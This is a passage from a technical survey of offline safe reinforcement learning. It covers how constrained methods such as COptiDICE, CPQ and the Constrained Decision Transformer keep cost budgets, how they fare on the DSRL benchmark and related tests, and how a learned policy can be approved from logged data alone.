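$$\lambda_{t+1} = B\,\frac{\lambda_t\, e^{\eta z_t}}{\lambda_t\, e^{\eta z_t} + (B - \lambda_t)}.$$

With $B = 20$ and $\eta = 1$, an overrun of 0.5 raises a Lagrange multiplier of 10 to about 12.4. (Le and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would lower the multiplier after an overrun.) If there are several budgets, their multipliers share the same cap. Le and colleagues prefer this rule to plain addition because its regret grows much more slowly with the number of budgets.

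If the cap is too low, the algorithm can return a policy that exceeds the budget. With $B = 8$, fast still earns $2 - 8 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ per step after the penalty, which is more than slow earns, so the algorithm chooses the always-fast policy in every round. The average multiplier approaches 8, the gap closes, and the algorithm returns a policy whose estimated cost is twice the budget. Solving the problem exactly would require removing the cap.

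This algorithm can estimate a policy's cost without running it, but it doesn't account for errors in the estimates. Suppose $B = 20$ and the log has one breakage in 20 fast steps. The price starts at 10, and the algorithm chooses the "always fast" policy in the first round, with an estimated cost of exactly 0.5. The gap, which only measures whether the optimisation has finished, is zero, so the algorithm stops after one round and returns a policy with a true cost of 1.0.

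Fitted Q iteration adds a second risk because it maximises over every action, including those that barely appear in the log. Xu and colleagues object that the method assumes the behaviour policy explored enough, which is rarely true when actions are continuous and high-dimensional.

For the machine, the returned policy would choose randomly between always fast and always slow at the start of each run. An owner with a single machine would therefore run it at one speed forever. The expected cost would be the same as under the even mixture, but the cost of any one run would depend heavily on that first choice.

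### Applying the budget to an upper limit

A more cautious planner keeps the expected cost within the budget even at the highest breakage rate that is plausible given the log. This can be the one-sided 95% upper limit, the rate at which a log of the same size would contain that few breakages or fewer only 5% of the time. For two breakages in 20 fast steps, the limit is 0.28. At that rate, a policy that runs fast a share $q$ of the time has an expected discounted cost of $10 \times 0.28 \times q$, which is within the budget of 0.5 if $q$ is at most 18%. Running fast 18% of the time earns 11.8, compared with 15 for the best feasible policy. If none of the 20 fast steps had caused a breakage, the limit would be 0.14, and the policy could run fast 36% of the time and earn 13.6.

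| Breakages in 20 fast steps | Upper limit on breakage rate | Share of fast | True reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 13.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 12.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 11.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 11.2 | 0.12 |

All of these policies stay within the budget. At a true rate of 0.1, no log with 20 fast steps can lead this planner to exceed it, because even a log without breakages gives a limit above 0.1. The permitted 5% of failures would occur at other true rates. For example, if the true rate were 0.14, about 5% of logs would contain no breakages, and the resulting policy would exceed the budget very slightly.

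Caution reduces the planner's reward. Averaged over all possible logs, the cautious planner earns about 12.0, 3 less than the best feasible policy. The plug-in planner earned 16.3, but only because it exceeded the budget in many cases. With more data, the cautious planner loses less reward. If a tenth of the fast steps cause a breakage, a log with 200 fast steps gives a limit of 0.142 and a reward of 13.5, and a log with 2,000 gives a limit of 0.112 and a reward of 14.5.

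The calculation assumes that slow is known to be harmless. If its breakage rate is also estimated from the log, caution reduces the reward further, because 180 steps without a breakage are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.017. With a separate 95% limit for each speed and two breakages in the fast steps, the permitted share of fast falls from 18% to 13%, and the reward falls to 11.3.

A planner with more options also needs wider limits. Suppose the machine had ten fast settings, each with 20 logged steps and no breakages. The probability that all ten 95% limits hold could be only about 60%, and the planner would tend to pick a setting whose limit was too low. Allowing each limit a 0.5% chance of error restores the overall probability to 95%, but it raises the limit from 0.14 to 0.23 and lowers the reward from 13.6 to 12.1.

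### COptiDICE

With many states, there is no single breakage rate to bound. Lee and colleagues start from the linear program for known dynamics and subtract a penalty for departing from the log:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu_D(s,a)}\right)\right],$$

subject to the flow equations and the cost budget. The function $f$ is strictly convex with $f(1) = 0$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary linear program.

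The log does not contain the transition probabilities that the flow equations require. Lee and colleagues therefore give each state a multiplier $u(s)$ for its flow equation, and rearrange the Lagrangian so that it depends on the log only through averages. For given multipliers, the best ratio of the policy's visits to the log's has a closed form:

$$w(s,a) = \max\!\left\{0,\; (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right\}, \qquad e(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')] - u(s).$$

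The quantity $e$ measures how far an action's value, after the penalty for cost, exceeds the state's value. With $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, for example, the ratio is $1 + e/\alpha$, with negative values set to zero. Actions with $e = 0$ appear as often as in the log, and actions with $e > 0$ appear more often. The only remaining unknowns are $\lambda$ and $u$, which a single convex minimisation can in principle find. This avoids the unstable joint training of the policy, the value estimates and the multiplier $\lambda$.

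The penalty also breaks the tie that makes a fixed price insufficient for the machine. With the function above, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the true breakage rate, the even mixture becomes the only best policy at a price of about 5.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is so strong that the policy runs the machine fast only 19% of the time, and the budget has no effect. Only the budget is a hard limit, so a policy can move as far from an unsafe log as the budget requires. If closeness to the log were also a hard limit, there might be no policy that satisfies both.

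So far the method still relies on an estimated cost. The second part of COptiDICE replaces that estimate with a worst case over other logs that resemble the real one. Holding $w$ fixed, it solves

$$\max_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, D) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\tilde p$ assigns new weights to the records and must also satisfy a version of the flow equations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. The solution gives costly records exponentially more weight. The price $\lambda$ then rises whenever this inflated cost, instead of the estimate, exceeds the budget.

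For the machine with two breakages, the flow condition fixes the total weight of the fast steps at 10%, so the adversary can only shift weight from harmless fast steps to the two where the machine broke. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.013 raises those two steps' share of the fast-step weight from 10% to 28%, which matches the upper limit calculated above.

But reweighting cannot add a cost that is missing from the log. If none of the 20 fast steps caused a breakage, the worst-case cost is zero for every $\epsilon$, and the planner chooses the always-fast policy, even though the exact limit for this log was 0.14. COptiDICE therefore guards only against costs that appear in the log but are under-represented.

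Its upper bound also has no stated confidence level. CoinDICE, the evaluation method it builds on, derives $\epsilon$ from a chosen confidence level and the number of records. CoinDICE's guarantee holds for a given policy as the log grows. Lee and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ by hand and optimise the policy against the resulting bound. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy more cautious, but doesn't show how often the policy will exceed the budget.

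The neural-network version adds further approximations. It replaces the average over next states in $e$ with the single next state in each record, which biases the objective unless the transitions are deterministic. It also estimates the logarithm of an average from small batches, which adds more bias. When actions are continuous, the method cannot compute the policy from the ratios by division, so it trains a network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by $w$.

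### Projecting a policy onto the budget

Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, criticise earlier methods for guaranteeing only that an estimated cost will converge to a value below the budget. Their own method, COPO, works in two stages. The first finds the policy with the highest reward and ignores the cost. The second finds the policy closest to it that meets the budget:

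$$\min_\pi\; \alpha\, D(\nu_\pi, \nu_R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\nu_R$ is the occupancy measure of the first policy and $D$ is a distance that the designer chooses. They work mainly with long-run average costs.

For the two-speed machine, the first stage chooses to always run fast, and the second correctly chooses the even mixture. But the closest feasible policy is not always the best one. Suppose each step falls at random on one of two machines, both of which break in 10% of fast steps. Running fast earns an extra 3 per step on the first machine and an extra 1 on the second. Always running both fast costs 1.0. The best way to halve that cost is to run only the first machine fast, for an extra reward of 15. The closest policy under a distance that treats the machines alike, such as the squared difference in the share of fast steps, instead runs each machine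 fast half the time, for an extra reward of 10.

Polosky and colleagues also replace the estimate in the second stage with an upper confidence bound on a weighted sum of the policy's cost and its distance from the reward-optimal policy. Since a distance is never negative, the bound also applies to the cost, but loosely. A tight budget forces the policy far from the reward-optimal one, and this larger distance loosens the bound when the designer most needs a precise figure for the cost.

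The width of the bound depends on a tolerance $\xi$. Setting $\xi$ to 3.84 gives a 95% guarantee, but only in the limit as the log grows. Polosky and colleagues also prove a version for finite logs, whose probability of error contains the factor $6e^{-\xi/18}$. For this factor alone to be 0.05, $\xi$ must be about 86, and further terms for the complexity of the functions and the size of the log raise it more. Using 3.84 gives a tighter bound but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

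### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

It is hard to compute an upper confidence limit on a neural network's cost estimate for actions that don't appear in the data. Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), from Xu and colleagues, instead raises the estimated cost of such actions until they appear to break the budget.

CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar actions. This network compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training pushes these codes towards a standard bell curve. If an action's code lies far from that curve, the action probably did not come from the log, and CPQ marks it as unfamiliar.

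The network that estimates future cost then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s, a_{\text{unfamiliar}})\big],$$

where the target is the same as in FQE. The first term fits the log, and the second raises the estimate for unfamiliar actions. CPQ adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, and stops increasing it once these estimates exceed 1.5 times the budget.

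Xu and colleagues found that a price does not work well with cost estimates distorted in this way. CPQ therefore uses them only as a test. When it estimates future reward, its target is

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le d\}\; Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the budget and 0 otherwise. An action that fails the test counts as earning nothing from then on. The policy maximises the same filtered reward, so it has no reason to choose actions that are either costly or unfamiliar.

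CPQ addresses extrapolation, the main danger that Ostrovski and colleagues found in passive learning, but not chance errors in the estimates for familiar actions. If the autoencoder classifies running fast as familiar, CPQ uses the recorded breakages without adjustment. With one breakage in 20 fast steps, always running fast has an estimated cost of 0.5 and passes the test, but its true cost is 1.0. If the autoencoder classifies running fast as unfamiliar, the machine always runs slow and earns 10. CPQ doesn't treat an action with 20 records as riskier than one with 2,000, as long as both are familiar.

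Applying the test to single actions can also rule out a policy that meets the budget. Under the even mixture, the true future cost of a fast step is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so fast fails the test even though the mixture exactly meets the budget of 0.5. Fast passes only while the policy uses it at most 44% of the time. A policy that changes gradually would stay near that share and earn about 14.4 instead of 15.

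Some states may have no action that passes the test. In the earlier example, a faulty machine has an expected cost of 0.8 at any speed, so every action there is valued at zero, and the policy has no basis for choosing the least harmful one. Valuing failed actions at zero is also pessimistic only if rewards cannot be negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. Subtracting 3 from every reward would leave the original problem unchanged, but the machine would then earn −10 or −20, and an action that failed the test would look better than either because it would still be valued at zero.

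Xu and colleagues prove that, when $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated cost of every unfamiliar action exceeds the budget. The penalty in the proof is proportional to the ratio $\nu(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$, where $\nu$ is the distribution that generates the unfamiliar actions. The theorem assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes took each of these actions, so it covers rare actions but not those the policy never took. The penalty also spreads backwards to familiar actions that lead to states where the policy may do something unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues report that the autoencoder sometimes marks familiar actions as unfamiliar, which makes the policy more cautious than the budget requires.

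### Imitating runs with a target cost

The methods so far all depend on an estimate of future cost, and errors in that estimate can distort the penalty or the test. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which doesn't use such an estimate. CDT learns to predict each action in a logged run from the reward and cost that the run went on to accumulate.

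Each step of a logged run gets two labels, the total reward and the total cost from that step to the end. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the action at that step from these labels and the recent states and actions. At deployment, the designer enters a target, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received and uses what remains as the next target. The same network can handle many budgets, whereas a method with a Lagrange multiplier usually needs retraining for each one.

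A designer may ask for a combination of reward and cost that no logged run achieved. The network might then reach the reward but exceed the cost, or stay within the cost but miss the reward. Liu and colleagues train it to accept less reward to stay within the cost limit by adding relabelled copies of safe runs to the data. Suppose the best logged run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70 at a cost of 8. For a target reward of 80 and cost of 10, they add a copy of that run with 10 added to every reward label and 2 to every cost label. The network then learns to respond to that target with the safe run that earns 70.

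This approach has the same weakness as filtering runs by their recorded cost, because a run's total depends partly on luck. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a perfect network would learn from unlimited data. If $F$ is the target pair of reward and cost, it would learn

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(F \mid s, a)}{P(F \mid s)}.$$

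This is the behaviour policy, reweighted towards actions that more often preceded the target outcome. In the machine example, the target might be a reward of 20 with no cost over ten steps. The only logged runs that match are those in which the machine ran fast at every step and, by chance, did not break. The network therefore learns to always run the machine fast, even though this causes an average of one breakage per ten steps.

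After the first breakage, the remaining cost target is −1, which no logged run had, so the network must extrapolate. Brahmanage and Kumar noted this problem with subtracting past costs from a budget when outcomes are random.

To guard against lucky runs, Liu and colleagues remove runs with abnormal combinations of reward and cost, and base each relabelled copy on a run near the best one instead of always using the best. These steps help when luck is rare enough to stand out. In the machine's log it doesn't stand out, because most fast steps cause no breakage.

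Bai and colleagues prove that the network's average reward and cost stay close to the target if the environment is nearly deterministic and the log contains enough runs that match. Their bound on the mismatch is a constant times

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step has an unexpected outcome, $\alpha_F$ is the probability that a logged run hits the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. For the machine, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A ten-step run with a reward of 15 and no cost has a probability of about 0.0009, so the bound is about 11,400 times the constant, in a problem where ten steps can cost at most 10. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. As printed, it also limits only how far the true cost can fall below the target, whereas safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above it. The surrounding discussion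 treats the bound as covering both directions.

Two successors to CDT try to treat cost differently from reward. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that few logged runs have a cost close to the budget, so a network given exactly that cost as its target has few examples to imitate. Its method, B2R, deletes all runs over the budget and shifts the cost labels of the rest so that every run starts at the budget. With a budget of 10, the labels of a run that cost 4 fall from 10 to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. The network then learns from all the safe runs instead of only those near the budget.

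This makes the cost label a ceiling instead of a target to match. But the designer has to choose the budget before training, because both the filter and the shift depend on it. Like any selection by recorded cost, the filter also keeps runs whose costs were low by chance.

Bai and colleagues' RCDT, the other successor, keeps the variable target. In training, it gives more weight to logged runs with high reward and low cost, and adds a term that encourages actions with high estimated future reward. It also penalises estimated future cost, using a multiplier that rises when the average estimate exceeds a reference level. These additions favour good runs that are rare in the log, but they bring back the learned cost estimate and the multiplier that CDT avoided, along with their errors. The average is also taken over all states in the logged runs, including late ones with less cost still to come,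 so it can be lower than the cost of a whole run, and the multiplier may stop rising too soon.

### Replacing the budget with a set of safe states

Another way to avoid estimating the exact level of an average cost is to require zero cost. The task is then to find the states from which some policy can avoid harm forever, and to stay among them. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. If transitions are deterministic, the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from $s$ satisfies

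$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A state is feasible if $V(s) \le 0$. A car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop has a positive $V$, although it has not yet hit anything.

This recursion uses the maximum over time instead of a discounted sum, so a late collision counts as much as an early one. Only the sign of $V$ matters, so errors in $V$ are harmless unless they change its sign. There is also no Lagrange multiplier to tune.

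Offline methods differ in how they use such a set. Bai and colleagues describe two of them. FISOR looks for the largest feasible region that the log supports, then uses one objective in feasible states and another in infeasible ones. It trains its policy by weighted imitation of logged actions. LSPC learns a compressed representation of the logged actions and confines the policy to a region of it that reflects both reward and cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* describes a third method, FAWAC, which gives less weight to actions that a learned feasibility estimate marks as unsafe. Wang and Zhang's viability method belongs to the same family.

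Taking the minimum in the recursion creates the same bias as searching for the lowest estimated cost. If a single unfamiliar action wrongly appears safe, an infeasible state appears feasible, and so do the states that lead to it. This is why it matters that the region has support in the log.

Random harm is a greater problem. When the same action can have several outcomes, a policy that must never cause harm has to avoid every action with a harmful outcome, however unlikely, but the log shows only the outcomes that happened. If none of the 20 fast steps caused a breakage, a method that relies only on the log would always run the machine fast, at a true cost of 1.0 when the aim was zero. If the log does contain a breakage, the method correctly rejects running fast. These methods therefore work better for harms that are predictable from the state, such as collisions of vehicles with known braking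 distances, than for breakages that occur by chance.

### Supplying the missing violations

A feasible set learned from carefully supervised operation can be badly wrong, because the log contains no violations from which to infer the constraint. Xue and colleagues build a cost function from a written description of the constraint. This partly solves the problem, because the function can assign a cost to states that aren't in the log.

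To identify states that look safe but from which a violation is unavoidable, a program needs a model of how the robot moves as well as a cost function. Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. The operators halt it 0.3 metres from a wall, and the recorded cost is zero. A model of the robot's motion, fitted to the rest of the log, can simulate how the run would have continued without the operators. The simulated robot hits the wall even under full braking, and the cost function assigns a cost to the collision, so the program can classify the last recorded state as infeasible.

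The result depends on the model being accurate where the log has the least data. If the log records the operators' emergency stops as ordinary transitions, a fitted model may predict that robots stop by themselves near walls, and the collisions disappear from the simulation. The simulation also cannot record a harm that the description leaves out.

A description also identifies which events are harmful without giving their frequency. The machine's owner already knows that a breakage is bad and needs to know the breakage rate. Rewording the constraint can't supply that rate, but a manufacturer's guarantee could. If the manufacturer correctly guaranteed a rate of at most 0.12, the owner could run the machine fast 42% of the time and earn 14.2, which is more than even a log without breakages would justify.

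## How well do these algorithms keep the budget when they are run?

Researchers test these algorithms by training a policy on logged data and then running it in a simulator, where they can measure its cost directly. Most of the older methods exceed the budget on more than half of the standard tasks. The best recent methods stay within the budget on nearly all of them, but that result uses the average cost of several trained policies, and a single policy can still go far over budget.

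### The first tests

Le and colleagues first tried their learning algorithm on the frozen lake, where the danger is falling into a hole. They logged 5,000 runs of a behaviour policy that mixed random moves into the shortest path. The budget was 0.1, which allowed roughly a 10% chance of falling in and was about three quarters of the behaviour policy's cost. The learned policy met the budget throughout and reached the goal about as well as a policy trained online without a constraint. This was an easy case because a fall ends the run, so reaching the goal already requires avoiding holes.

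The racing car was a harder test. The log held about 1,500 runs, or 94,000 steps, from an online program. One constraint limited braking and the other limited distance from the centre of the lane, each to 75% of the online program's level. Both conflict with driving fast. The policy broke the braking limit in the first few rounds of training but ended within both limits, and its score on the main objective was comparable to that of an online program without these limits. An older method, given the same Lagrange multipliers, did not meet the limits acceptably.

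Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on simulated control tasks that included a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. In most of their logs, 80% of the runs satisfied the constraint. Policies that copied the log generally stayed within the budget but earned little reward. The simpler version of COptiDICE, which uses its cost estimate directly, often went over budget. The full version, which uses an upper bound on the cost, went over less and still earned much more reward than copying. When only 50% or 20% of the runs in the walker logs satisfied the constraint, the rewards and costs of all the methods rose. The simpler version then went far over budget, while the full version kept to it better.

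### A common benchmark

These early results are hard to compare because each group chose its own tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced DSRL, a shared set of 38 tasks in three simulators. In the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle or run. The eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks are shorter versions of circling and running, and the nine MetaDrive tasks involve driving on roads.

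The benchmark's developers produced the logs by training online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded more than 75,000 runs. They then removed runs whose reward and cost were close to those of many others, so that each log covers a wide range of outcomes. These logs are easier to learn from than many real ones because they contain good runs at many levels of cost and, unlike the logs of carefully supervised robots, many violations.

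If $R$ is a policy's average total reward per episode, $C$ its average total cost and $\kappa$ the budget, the two scores are

$$\text{reward score} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{cost score} = \frac{C}{\kappa},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. (A small constant prevents division by zero when $\kappa = 0$.) A cost score of at most 1 means that the policy kept the budget. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each published score is an average over the three budgets, three training runs with different random seeds, and 20 test episodes for each policy.

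The table gives results for the 29 robot tasks and the nine driving tasks. BC-All imitates the whole log, and BC-Safe imitates only the runs that kept the budget. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline methods.

| Method | Robot tasks within budget (of 29) | Average reward score, robots | Average reward score, driving | Average cost score, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
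| BC-Safe | 23 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| CDT | 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| CPQ | 11 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2.77 |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| BC-All | 7 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 5 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

BC-Safe, the simplest safety measure, deletes the unsafe runs and imitates the rest, and it kept the budget most often. The detailed results show it above the threshold on six of the 29 tasks, with a cost score of 3.38 on one of them, although the benchmark's commentary describes it as below the threshold on every task. Its success is also partly due to the simulators. Lee and colleagues describe control tasks in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Safety Gymnasium, as deterministic, so a run there rarely records a low cost by luck.

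The benchmark's developers tested the effect of luck by relabelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward. Several methods got much worse. CPQ's reward fell sharply on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, and its cost rose. They also deleted the more rewarding half of the low-cost runs, which left a log where high reward usually came with high cost. On the Bullet tasks, this usually led to policies with high rewards and high costs. Larger logs lowered the cost of most methods, and CDT handled small ones best.

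A policy that achieves nothing can also easily stay within the budget. CPQ's average reward on the driving tasks is slightly below the lowest recorded total. One of its 11 successes is on AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot is supposed to run and CPQ has a cost score of 0 and a reward score of −1.01.

According to the benchmark paper, CPQ, COptiDICE and the two Lagrangian methods fail because of errors in estimating cost, which make some policies unsafe and others far too conservative.

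### Recent results

B2R, from *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), imitates safe runs with shifted cost labels and reportedly keeps the budget on 35 of the 38 tasks. Two of its three failures are on the Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a car drives in a circle, where its cost scores are 2.14 and 1.90. It keeps the budget on 19 of the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, compared with 17 for BC-Safe and 9 for CDT. Its average reward score on those 21 tasks is 0.42, between BC-Safe's 0.34 and CDT's 0.54. Much of its advantage over BC-Safe is therefore higher reward at about the same level of safety.

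These scores use the benchmark's original budgets. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests nine methods on the eight Bullet tasks with a budget of only 5. The paper's method, O3SRL, trains a standard offline algorithm on the reward minus a weighted cost. During training, it switches between a few candidate weights based on how well each has performed. Two of the other methods are built to handle budgets that change after training. CAPS switches between several trained policies, and CCAC gives the budget to its networks as an input.

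| Method | Tasks within budget (of 8), average over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 | Tasks within budget (of 8), budget of 5 | Average reward score, budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | – | 8 | 0.51 |
| CAPS | – | 6 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | – | 6 | 0.37 |
| CPQ | 4 | 5 | 0.30 |
| CCAC | – | 4 | 0.59 |
| CDT | 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| BC-Safe | 6 | 1 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

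The first column of results comes from the 2023 benchmark, which did not include the newer methods. With tighter budgets, the number of tasks on which BC-Safe keeps the budget falls from six to one. This is probably because imitation always introduces some error, and one extra unit of cost is 20% of a budget of 5 but only 2.5% of a budget of 40. A tight budget also leaves fewer logged runs to imitate.

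O3SRL was also within budget on six of seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 10. CAPS was within budget on five, and CCAC and FISOR on four each. FISOR is designed for zero cost, but its average costs were 15 and 18 times the budget, or about 150 and 180 per episode, in the two tasks where a point-shaped robot circles.

### Disagreements about the same methods

Lee and colleagues found COptiDICE fairly reliable, but in the benchmark it exceeds the budget on most tasks. The published scores suggest that the benchmark's version of COptiDICE barely responds to the budget. If a policy costs $C$ per episode whatever the budget, its average score over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 is

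$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{10} + \frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40}\right) \approx 0.058\,C.$$

On AntCircle, COptiDICE's average score of 5.04 implies a cost of about 86. In the 2025 test with a budget of 5, which used the benchmark's code where available, its score of 17.40 implies a cost of 87. The two calculations also agree on CarCircle, at about 54, and on AntRun, at about 16. BEAR-Lag shows the same pattern on BallCircle, CarCircle and AntCircle. Lee and colleagues showed that COptiDICE becomes more cautious as its parameter $\epsilon$ grows, so its costs here may be due more to the benchmark's settings than to the method.

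Some other differences look like copying errors. For BCQ-Lag on DroneRun, the benchmark reports a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 5.54, but the B2R paper reports 0.42 and 2.47, which are the benchmark's figures for BEAR-Lag. The O3SRL paper's discussion gives rewards of 0.23 for CAPS and 0.27 for FISOR on BallCircle, but its results table gives 0.33 and 0.32. These differences don't affect which methods are within budget, but they do change the apparent size of the gaps between methods.

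### What a passing score means

The benchmark limits the undiscounted total cost of an episode, so its scores don't directly show whether a policy meets a discounted budget. The O3SRL paper defines its constraint with a discount factor but scores policies on the cumulative cost.

Averaging over three budgets can also hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 16 per episode has cost scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is about 0.93, so the policy passes even though it is 60% over the smallest budget. This is probably how COptiDICE passed on AntRun, with an average score of 0.94.

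Averaging over random seeds hides differences between policies trained on the same log. O3SRL's cost score on DroneRun is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the three trained policies. Costs in this benchmark can't be negative, so the three scores must be roughly 0, 0 and 2, which means one policy's cost was about twice the budget. CDT's score of 0.90 on CarRun, with a standard deviation of 0.34, likewise means that at least one of its policies went over budget. If a task counts only when all three policies keep the budget, O3SRL passes seven of the eight tasks with a budget of 5, and CAPS and FISOR still pass six. This stricter count matters more to a designer who trains and deploys a single policy.

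Even for a single policy, 20 episodes are too few to detect rare harm. Suppose the budget is 5, and each episode has a 10% chance of an accident that costs 100. The expected cost is 10, twice the budget, but there is a 12% chance that 20 test episodes contain no accident and the policy gets a cost score of 0. Running three policies for 20 episodes each is also rarely enough to distinguish close scores, such as 0.98, which is within the budget, and 1.02, which is over it.

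### Choosing settings by running the policy

The O3SRL paper objects to methods that fix the Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost) in advance, because choosing a good value would normally require runs in the environment, which an offline user can't make. Its own experiment on DroneCircle, with a budget of 5, shows how much the choice matters. The five candidate values, from lowest to highest, give costs of 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0 times the budget. Moving from the third value to the fourth is enough to take the policy from well over budget to no cost.

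O3SRL chooses from a list of penalty weights during training, without running the policy, but someone still has to choose the list. The table shows how the largest weight on the list affects the results on the eight Bullet tasks.

| Highest price allowed | Tasks within budget | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.46 |

The paper recommends 5 based on these simulator results, and reports its main comparison with that value on the same eight tasks. It also justifies using five candidate Lagrange multipliers by the scores that two, five and ten candidates achieved on six of the tasks. For larger budgets, it recommends a list with more low multipliers. On DroneCircle with a budget of 40, this list raises the reward score from 0.45 to 0.65, and the paper's comparison of budgets also reports 0.65. That comparison is therefore weak support for the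 paper's claim that O3SRL doesn't rely on tuning for a particular budget.

A maximum Lagrange multiplier of 5 has no special meaning outside these tasks, because the right multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. The two-speed machine needs a multiplier of 10, so a maximum of 5 would be too low, and someone who has to estimate the breakage rate from the log might not notice.

Other choices are also hard to check without running the policy. CDT needs a target reward, and a user with only logged data can't try several to see which are too high for that data to support. O3SRL's convergence proof applies to the average of all the policies from training, but the tested version returns only the last one to save memory. The evidence that the last policy is good enough comes from the simulator.

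Some results depend less on such choices than others. The benchmark used the same CDT settings for every task instead of tuning them for each one. O3SRL's tests used the policy at the end of a fixed number of training steps, rather than the version with the best simulator score during training. Le and colleagues suggest choosing a single policy from their mixture using cost and reward estimates computed from the log alone.

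Researchers need to run policies in a simulator to find out whether a method works. Without one, nobody would know that BC-Safe usually fails with a budget of 5, or that O3SRL becomes unsafe when its Lagrange multiplier is capped at 2. But when researchers also choose settings by running policies and then report scores on the same tasks, the scores measure how well the method does with good settings, which an offline user may not find.

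A better test would choose every setting on one group of tasks and report the results on another. O3SRL's results on the seven Safety Gymnasium tasks come close to such a test if it was run with its Bullet settings. It was within budget on six of those tasks, and its average cost on the seventh was 31% over budget.

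## Can a policy be approved for deployment from logged data alone?

Benchmark researchers run a policy to check whether it stays within its cost budget, but a designer who has only logged data must decide whether to deploy a policy without running it. The designer can withhold part of the log from the learning algorithm and use it for a single pass-or-fail test of the learned policy. With enough data, this test can limit the chance of deploying a policy that exceeds its budget, provided that the system still behaves as it did when the log was recorded and the log contains all the relevant information.

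### Splitting the log

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) separates approving a policy from learning it. Its test checks whether a policy's expected reward is above a lower limit, and the same steps can check whether its expected cost is within a budget.

1. The designer fixes the budget $d$, the largest acceptable chance $\delta$ of releasing a policy that exceeds it, and a fallback policy.
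2. The designer splits the log into two parts, keeping each run whole.
3. An algorithm learns from the first part and nominates one candidate, $\pi_c$.
4. From the second part, the designer computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the candidate's cost, using a method that gives too low a bound for at most a share $\delta$ of logs.
5. If $U \le d$, the designer releases the candidate. Otherwise the result is "no solution found", and the fallback policy stays in use.

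An infeasible candidate costs more than $d$, so it can pass only if $U$ is below its true cost. Therefore

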